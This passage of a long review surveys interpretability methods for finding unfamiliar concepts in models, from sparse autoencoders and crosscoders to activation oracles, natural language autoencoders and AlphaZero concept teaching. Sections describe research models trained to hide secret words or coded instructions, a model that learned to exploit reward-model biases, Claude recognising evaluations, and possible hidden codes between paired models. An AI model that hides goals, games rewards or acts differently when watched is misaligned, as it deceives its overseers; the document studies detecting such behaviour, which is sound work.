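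The directions in that version were not completely random, because training could move each one as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was unrelated to at the start. Two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity with a magnitude of around 0.02, so the constraint left plenty of room for learning.

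Completely fixed directions did worse. The share of variance that one SAE design explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another's score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But a single feature still identified known concepts as accurately as one from an ordinary SAE (0.70). With tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

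### Different lists for the same model

If the list were a property of the model, training a second SAE on the same activations should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in the first SAE with one in the second so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

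The SAEs shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that people would easily recognise, and presumably unfamiliar ones too. A feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

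The instability depends partly on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the traditional penalty than between TopK SAEs, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with longer feature lists. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that how an SAE functions does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

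Two lists can disagree without either being wrong about the activations. Lists A and B both rebuild every word exactly. Similarly, the rival accounts of networks that learn group arithmetic described real properties of the same neurons. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a list as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as an exhaustive inventory of the features a model uses.

Researchers don't know the correct list of features for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only 3. When some directions were much more common than others, as the researchers expect in real models, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four still explained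 71% of the variance. The directions they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones, which is a serious weakness if novel concepts are rare.

### Features inside other features

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

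The test for completeness was to add features from a longer list to a shorter one. If a new feature reduces the reconstruction error, the shorter list was missing something. If it increases the error, the two lists probably overlap, and the SAE now adds the same information twice. The list of 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in the list of 768, and adding features of this kind tended to improve reconstruction. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts that activated it, the 768-feature SAE had an error of 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other texts. The 1,536-feature SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

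To find out whether the features break down further, the researchers trained another SAE on the directions of an existing one. It rebuilt 49,152 features from a list of 2,304 smaller parts, using about four for each feature, and explained 55% of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein combined parts such as "science and scientists", "famous people", "German" and words that start with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

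Longer lists therefore add missing concepts, but they combine concepts that shorter lists keep apart. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single length gives the right list, and recommend choosing a length that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their findings support the earlier worry that a network may have several equally good ontologies, although they tested only two language models and no very long lists.

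Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption also happens in real models, which matters for anyone who wants to monitor a concept. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and did well as a classifier, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth as large as the first feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but hardly mattered when the researchers had first removed its "starts with S" component.

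If a researcher deleted the main feature to remove "starts with S", the model could still spell "short". The model may have a conceptual Doppelgänger of "starts with S", or it may have only one direction for the concept, which the SAE has divided between two features. Researchers would need to rule out the second explanation before concluding that a model has two versions of a concept. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Their measure probably underestimates how common it is, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over.

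Besides absorption, they found more ordinary splitting, such as one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. This is less of a problem because a researcher can find both features and combine them.

### What the list leaves out

Even long lists of features don't reconstruct a model's activations completely. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the part that is left out in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). If a longer list would reconstruct this remainder, it only means that current SAEs are too small. They tested this on SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using a linear formula to predict the remainder from the original activations.

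The formula could predict about half of the remainder. This half shrank as the lists grew, which suggests that it contained features the shorter lists had missed. In the middle layers, the unpredictable half stayed about the same size however long the list was, as long as the number of active features was the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the unpredictable half, the SAEs reconstructed it less well than the predictable half, and their features were harder to interpret. Leaving out the unpredictable half also made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to its size.

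The poor reconstruction suggests that the stubborn half contains fewer undiscovered features of the kind SAEs can learn. Engels and colleagues favour this explanation, although a feature that is hard to interpret could in principle be an unfamiliar concept. Some of the stubborn half may not be a sum of separate directions. Earlier research found, for example, that language models arrange some concepts in circles. Researchers can measure how much an SAE misses, which they can't do with a probe, but they can't tell from that measurement what it misses.

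### Features that only one model has

Comparing two models might reveal new concepts more directly. Companies usually turn a base model, which continues any text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A feature that the chat model has and the base model lacks may represent something the chat model learned during that further training.

A *crosscoder* is a kind of SAE designed for this comparison. It processes the same text with both models and uses one set of feature values f for both, but each feature has a separate direction for each model. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

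Δ = ½ (1 + (length in chat model − length in base model) / the greater of the two lengths)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature. A value of 1 means that the feature's direction has zero length in the base model. Earlier researchers interpreted such features as concepts that chat training had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these "chat-only" features were artefacts. They trained a crosscoder with the traditional sparsity penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and got 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model. The penalty can produce such features in two ways.

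The first is shrinkage. If a feature has strength *a* in a model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength *s*, the loss is (*a* − *s*)² + λ*s*. This loss is lowest at *s* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model gets reconstructed strengths of 0.95 and 0, so Δ is 1 even though both models have the concept.

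The second arises because the penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's two directions. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model receives the same total penalty as two separate features, each with a length of 1 in only one model, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

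To detect these artefacts, they found the scaling factor that made each chat-only feature best fit the base model's activations, then divided it by the equivalent factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, and it largely avoided both problems. Its chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several reasons to refuse a request.

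Minder and colleagues doubted the original chat-only features partly because relatively few were interpretable. They confirmed their doubts with a test that didn't depend on interpretation. Without such a test, the same suspicion could lead researchers to discard a genuinely novel concept.

This kind of comparison could also miss diasystemic novelty, because each of its many shifts is small. Suppose chat training raised the strength of 10,000 features from 1 to 1.01. With the same penalty, the crosscoder would rebuild each feature at a strength of 0.95 for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model. Δ would be about 0.505, so all 10,000 would count as shared. A crosscoder could still find the overall pattern if it assigned a feature to the combined direction.

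Averaging can reveal a small but consistent change in a model without a list of its features. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow subject, using only the first few words of unrelated texts. The researchers averaged the differences in activations across 10,000 texts and added an amplified version of the average to the trained model's activations. A model trained on false facts about baking then produced text about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. However, all the subjects were familiar, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace.

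### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues claim that as vision and language models improve, they converge on a shared way of representing the world. They support this by checking whether the two kinds of model agree on which things are similar. For example, if a vision model places a photograph of a beagle near photographs of other dogs, a language model should place the photograph's caption near captions about other dogs.

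Models can agree in this way without having matching features. Lists A and B rebuild the same activations, so the distances between words are identical, but the lists divide those activations differently. The commenter sname predicted that the features of an image model and a text model would not match one-to-one, and this could be right even if the models converge. But Paulo and Belrose's results make a mismatch hard to interpret, because even two SAEs trained on the same model share less than half of their features.

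A successful match can be misleading too. Another team reported aligning SAE features from neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the collection that team used had started from the same random seed, and they think the alignment probably depended on this. A comparison between models should therefore use several SAEs per model, with different seeds, to show how much disagreement comes from the SAEs themselves.

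Even if all models learned the same concepts, those concepts could still be unfamiliar to people. If every advanced model learned a concept that humans lack, a crosscoder would simply list it as shared.

### Discovering concepts or detecting them

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's paper and a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The advice against using SAEs to act on known concepts has good support. If researchers already know a concept, they can usually label examples and train a probe. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no SAE's features identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. Feldhus and Kopf also cite results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes. A monitor for deception needs to catch nearly every case, but absorption can make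 an SAE feature miss cases that its label suggests it covers.

Discovery is less demanding, because a feature that misses some examples can still draw attention to a pattern, which researchers can then test on new data without the SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a related advantage, which is that an SAE can separate a concept into several features of differing importance, while an ordinary classifier provides one broad direction. The paper adds that researchers might have made some of its findings with ordinary classifiers too.

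Some researchers already use SAEs in this way. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used them to generate hypotheses from texts such as headlines and Yelp reviews. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, without requiring anyone to guess in advance where the models differ. It trains an SAE on a representation of each word in context and the probabilities that the language models assigned to that word, so a feature can capture both a type of text and a difference in performance.

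In this work, "unknown" usually means that the researchers did not know which concept would matter but could describe it in ordinary words once they saw the examples. Benson-Tilsen's novel concepts are harder because the examples might not suggest any description. An SAE could still help with the step that Pierucci and colleagues call identifying, as distinct from interpreting. Researchers could look for features that have poor labels but reappear in SAEs trained with different seeds, are absent when the network's weights are random, and change the model's behaviour predictably. Such features would be better candidates for novel concepts than the many other poorly labelled features, though researchers would still have to learn what they mean.

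## Describing activations in English

Researchers can train a language model to describe activations directly in English instead of labelling SAE features one at a time. A sentence can express relations that a list of active features leaves out. However, the model can write a plausible description that isn't based on the activations, and it may use the closest familiar word for something English has no word for.

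### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the target. Its input might be "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark is a placeholder for the target's activations at one word. When the oracle processes a placeholder, the researchers add the target's activations v to the oracle's own activations h:

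h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector has the direction of v but the length of h. For example, if v has length 250 and h has length 10, the formula shrinks v to length 10. The same oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the target's instructions. If the instructions tell the target to act like a pirate, the oracle might have to describe the assistant's tone.
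- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction. The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This requires no labels, so any text can supply examples.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets, although the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The researchers took activations from conversations that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them.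 On that task, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52%, but making the model itself continue a phrase such as "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations on an unrelated prompt before and after this training. The oracle could identify the subject of the training about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each case. Most of these models misbehaved only on the subject they were trained on, so the test mainly measured whether the oracle could name that subject, not whether it could recognise a harmful goal.

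In a summary of this work, Anthropic acknowledges that an oracle won't reveal what nobody thinks to ask about. An oracle may also make inferences that the target has not made. For example, the target's activations might encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from the facts and report that the target represents the user as Irish.

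### Answers that may not come from the activations

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports little success in applying the published oracles to reasoning models. Across 33 pieces of reasoning, 49.4% of the answers were vague. A typical one was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most mathematics problems. Other answers contained invented details. For example, when the target model was counting ways to arrange plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

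Correct answers can also mislead. Context prediction trains an oracle to recover nearby text, so it may reconstruct that text and answer from it as any reader would. It can also rely on knowledge from its own training. When the researchers asked about politically sensitive facts that Chinese models lie about, the oracle did as well or better without activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already asked, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, whether such descriptions convey anything that only the target's internals could supply.

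To find out, researchers need cases where the text is the same but the target's state is different. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete problem or one with information missing, such as a pool's area without its length and width. They inserted neutral phrases like "No, because it's a" from the reasoning about complete problems into the reasoning about incomplete ones. The oracle received activations only from those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, it gave the same answer about whether the model lacked information, and it never correctly identified what was missing. This is evidence against the oracle only if the activations on those words encoded the gap, which a separate probe could have checked.

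On another task, the target sometimes changed its answer to agree with the user. The oracle distinguished these cases with an AUROC of at most 0.60, while a probe reached 0.77, although the researchers tested the probe on its own training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes much of this weakness to oracles answering "No" by default. On a similar task, the original oracle's answers had an accuracy of only 0.50, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83.

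Jakkli and colleagues also found that when they added a faint "pirate" direction to the target's activations, the oracle detected it before the target's text visibly changed. Fine-tuning may add a similar constant direction to a model, which would explain why oracles do better on models with implanted secrets than on ordinary reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues changed the training to address these problems. They had a language model split the target's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first but might be answerable from the target's activations. They also used activations from five neighbouring layers, trained the oracle on text the target had written, and made the added vectors stronger. Together, these changes raised the oracle's score on AObench, their new set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new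 questions alone raised it to 0.310. The oracle's answers became less vague, but it still often invented details. When trained further on narrow tasks, it consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

One way to filter out invented answers is to ask the same question several times. For the secret words, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Agreement is a good test for a secret word because there is only one correct answer. If a concept had no name, ten accurate attempts might describe it in ten different ways, and the filter would discard them all.

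### Rebuilding activations from a description

Labelled examples cannot teach an oracle to describe a concept that people don't have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for labels. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives activations h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

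‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors, and the verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely when they lead to better reconstructions. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

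Reconstruction can be accurate even if the words don't have their ordinary meanings. In the toy vault network, the activations are (1, 1, 1) when the diamond is on the pedestal and there is no picture. The verbalizer could write "eggs" in that case, and the reconstructor could return (1, 1, 1) whenever it read "eggs", with zero error. This is the scrambled dictionary from model theory, now shared by two models. The two models could also hide information in punctuation or word order.

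To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary English. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarised what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions already explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Without it, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers also penalised the verbalizer for changing its output style too much during reinforcement learning.

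They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it did not depend much on the exact wording. But these tests would not expose a scrambled dictionary in which "eggs" consistently meant a diamond, because the reconstructor could learn that a paraphrase or translation of "eggs" also meant a diamond.

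Editing a description is a better test of what its words mean. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer's description suggested that Claude planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with words about mice and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations, and about half the time the rhyme then ended in "mouse" or "house".

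This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. But in another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number and also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. A scrambled dictionary would be unlikely to produce this result.

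A description can be false even when its words mean what they should. The NLAs' descriptions contained many false claims about the target's input text, at a roughly constant rate throughout training. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Removing a true claim generally harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims were also more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring words. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, because they had no way to check claims about the model's internal state.

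Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests one kind of claim about Claude's beliefs indirectly. On 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, descriptions of Claude's activations indicated that it knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Such descriptions became less common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic. But a verbalizer that only recognised test-like text would show the same pattern, so this comparison can't establish that the descriptions reflect what Claude believes. Their other experiment is more informative because it left the prompt unchanged. They added an "evaluation" direction to Claude's activations, and the descriptions mentioned evaluation more often.

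NLAs can also suggest explanations that nobody has thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the message. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

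In a harder test, an AI agent had to discover why a specially trained model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those biases. Agents with an NLA found the reason in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to this training data, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%. An SAE had features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but its models started as copies of the model trained on them. The NLA could therefore describe an idea missing from its own training text, but the model it described had already learned that idea in English.

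### What a model can put into words

A description can include only what a model is able to express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of its activity Claude can express, using a method that needs no second language model. They calculated how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying activations by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The activations make the model more likely to say the high-scoring tokens, now or later.

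The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Each token corresponds to one direction in the activations, and typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The SAE features that the lens didn't cover were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, so the rest of the variance isn't necessarily a hidden stream of thoughts. Even for a nameable concept, only 6% to 7% of its representation was in the part that the lens covers.

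That small part had a large effect on what Claude said. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". In another task, Claude had to choose something and name it. The new name was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials when the researchers swapped only the part of the concept that the lens covers, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

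Other behaviour did not depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish.

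This is close to the cup-weight test for conceptual Doppelgängers. A monitor that read only the verbalizable part would be wrong about which language Claude was going to write in. But the result does not establish that Claude has two concepts of Spanish, because the swap left most of the original representation in place, and Claude may have used that remainder to continue the text.

Information can also affect behaviour without appearing in the lens. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered correctly and numbers did appear. Claude can therefore use a familiar quantity in a form that the lens does not show, and put it into words only when the task requires it.

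The lens is also limited to single tokens from the model's vocabulary. No single token stands for "prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions into a model's input, so a reader has to notice "prompt" and "injection" and connect them. The researchers couldn't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

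### Adding a word to the vocabulary

If the vocabulary is the obstacle, researchers can extend it. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, summarises work with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim on *neologism learning*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect examples of a concept, such as answers that are all one short sentence.
2. They add a new word, written ~concept, and pair requests for "a ~concept answer" with those examples. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent this word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.
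3. They ask the model what the word means.
4. They put the model's description in place of the new word and check whether it produces the same behaviour. They call this plug-in evaluation.

When the researchers asked Gemma 3 4B for synonyms of the word it had learned from short answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", and the whole response was 11 words long, ending "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." So "lack" passed this test, though it had first looked like a failure, and it matched the tone of the new word better than asking for a single sentence did. It also partly worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave a 20-word recipe. Hewitt calls such descriptions *machine-only synonyms*. The post reports these as individual responses, not as an average score over many prompts.

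Plug-in evaluation can show that a familiar description is wrong even if nobody understands the right one. A person reading the suggestion "lack" would have rejected it, but "single-sentence" sounds right even though it produces a different tone. The evaluation covers only the behaviour that researchers measure, however. "Lack" and the new word may both shorten recipes but have different effects that nobody measured, so one could be a look-alike of the other.

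Longer descriptions can also simply describe the wrong concept. After learning a word from examples of incorrect answers, Gemma described such answers as truncated, incoherent and "like a digital shrug". But an incorrect answer can be fluent and complete, so Gemma may have described the nearest familiar idea of a bad answer instead of the concept in the examples. Researchers could check by giving Gemma the description as an instruction and counting how many of the resulting answers are wrong.

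English can often describe a concept it has no word for. A paragraph could have explained a hash table to someone in 1900, and an NLA's description can be a paragraph long. But training rewards an NLA only slightly more for an accurate paragraph than for a familiar word. Suppose a novel concept accounts for 5% of the variance in some activations, and the direction of the nearest familiar concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. If the verbalizer names the familiar concept, the reconstructor can recover up to 0.8² = 64% of that part. The other 36% is only 1.8% of the total variance. Current NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so nobody would notice the loss.

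The two models could reduce this error by coining a word for the concept, but researchers would have trouble telling a useful new word from a private code, and precautions against private codes would discourage useful new words too. The verbalizer also begins by imitating summaries in ordinary English. An activation oracle has even less opportunity to describe something new, because its training never rewards it for answering that no existing word fits. For now, these methods seem more likely to return the nearest familiar concept than to report one that English has no word for.

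Researchers could test this by training a model to use an invented category that takes a paragraph to define, without giving it the definition, and checking whether an NLA describes the category or substitutes something simpler. Neologism learning could provide a comparison, since the new word can refer to the category even if every English description fails. But neologism learning needs examples of the concept, and those are hard to choose if people don't have the concept.

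## New concepts taken from expert models in chess and biology

Researchers can teach a concept they have no word for by showing people examples, then check whether those people do better on new ones. Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Chess suits this experiment because centuries of recorded games provide a good estimate of what people already know, and because a chess move is easier to check than a new idea in science or medicine.

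AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers can accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it was never trained on human games or rewarded for humanlike play. AlphaZero's ontology therefore overlaps with ours. But probes for human concepts can't identify any concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

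### Directions that favour good plans

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can teach another to help it solve a task. They represent each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. To find the ideas behind plans, they compared the move sequence AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences its search had considered and rated lower.

Let z⁺ be the activations at some step of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ those at the same step of a lower-rated one. The researchers look for the direction v with the smallest total |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that, at every step,

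v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the concept has to be at least as strong throughout the preferred sequence. Minimising the total sets most entries of v to zero, which is meant to remove irrelevant information.

A direction made only of zeros would satisfy this inequality, so suppose the two sides must differ by at least 1. In a layer with two activations, the preferred sequence's activations might exceed the other's by (2, 1) at the first step and (1, −0.5) at the second. The smallest direction that works is (1, 0), which uses only the activation that is higher in the preferred sequence at both steps.

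The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of sequences that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them could be arbitrary. They also compared the preferred sequence with alternatives that branched off a few moves later, which makes it less likely that one direction mixes several ideas.

The method doesn't require anyone to name or label a concept, but it still makes assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are sparse and linear. The chess method relies on a similar theory, and it also assumes that a single concept explains a whole plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that take other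 forms.

To focus on advanced knowledge, the researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The researchers then passed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. The board positions themselves covered 728 and 730, so more varied positions did not seem to explain the difference. The researchers searched for concepts in this layer and in one other where AlphaZero's games also covered more directions.

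### Filters for teachability and novelty

With 16,384 activations in the late layer, it is easy to find a direction that fits a few sequences of moves. Many of the resulting directions represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

They tested teachability on another network:

1. For each direction, they found other positions where AlphaZero's preferred sequence satisfied the same inequalities. They called these positions *prototypes*.
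2. As a student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero from partway through its training. They used the latest version that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on prototypes it had not seen.

For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned a concept's positions faster from that concept's prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the test positions as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. However, the prototypes also improved the students' moves in random positions, so they partly taught general chess skill.

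This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then tested the rest for novelty by approximating each direction v in two ways, once with k directions taken from human games and once with k taken from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = ‖v − human approximation‖² − ‖v − AlphaZero approximation‖²

They kept a concept if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

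A concept can pass the novelty test even if human games account for most of it. For example, it passes with errors of 0.30 for the human approximation and 0.29 for AlphaZero's. The test also compares games, not what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it, or may consider it unsound. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty to people is partly subjective, since a complex new concept may be closely related to general concepts such as sacrificing a piece.

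The teachability test excludes anything a student network can't learn from examples, however much AlphaZero relies on it, so the researchers never show it to a person. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human reach. The 97.6% includes directions that were never useful concepts, so it is not an estimate of this.

Passing the test does not guarantee that people can learn a concept, either. The student is an earlier version of its teacher, with the same kind of network and the same history of self-play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) caution that what a network can learn may differ from what people can.

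### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. Each player first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

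| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

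Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If eight concepts improved, three stayed the same and two got worse, and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7. Caution also seems warranted because, if each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, at least eight would have improved about 5% of the time.

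Schut and colleagues report no control group of players who took both tests without the lesson, or who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. They did use random positions as a comparison when teaching the student networks, and found that some of the networks' improvement was general. Without these controls, easier puzzles in the second test might explain the players' gains. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves of any kind. The researchers mention both possibilities, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to priming because they already search for unusual ideas. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

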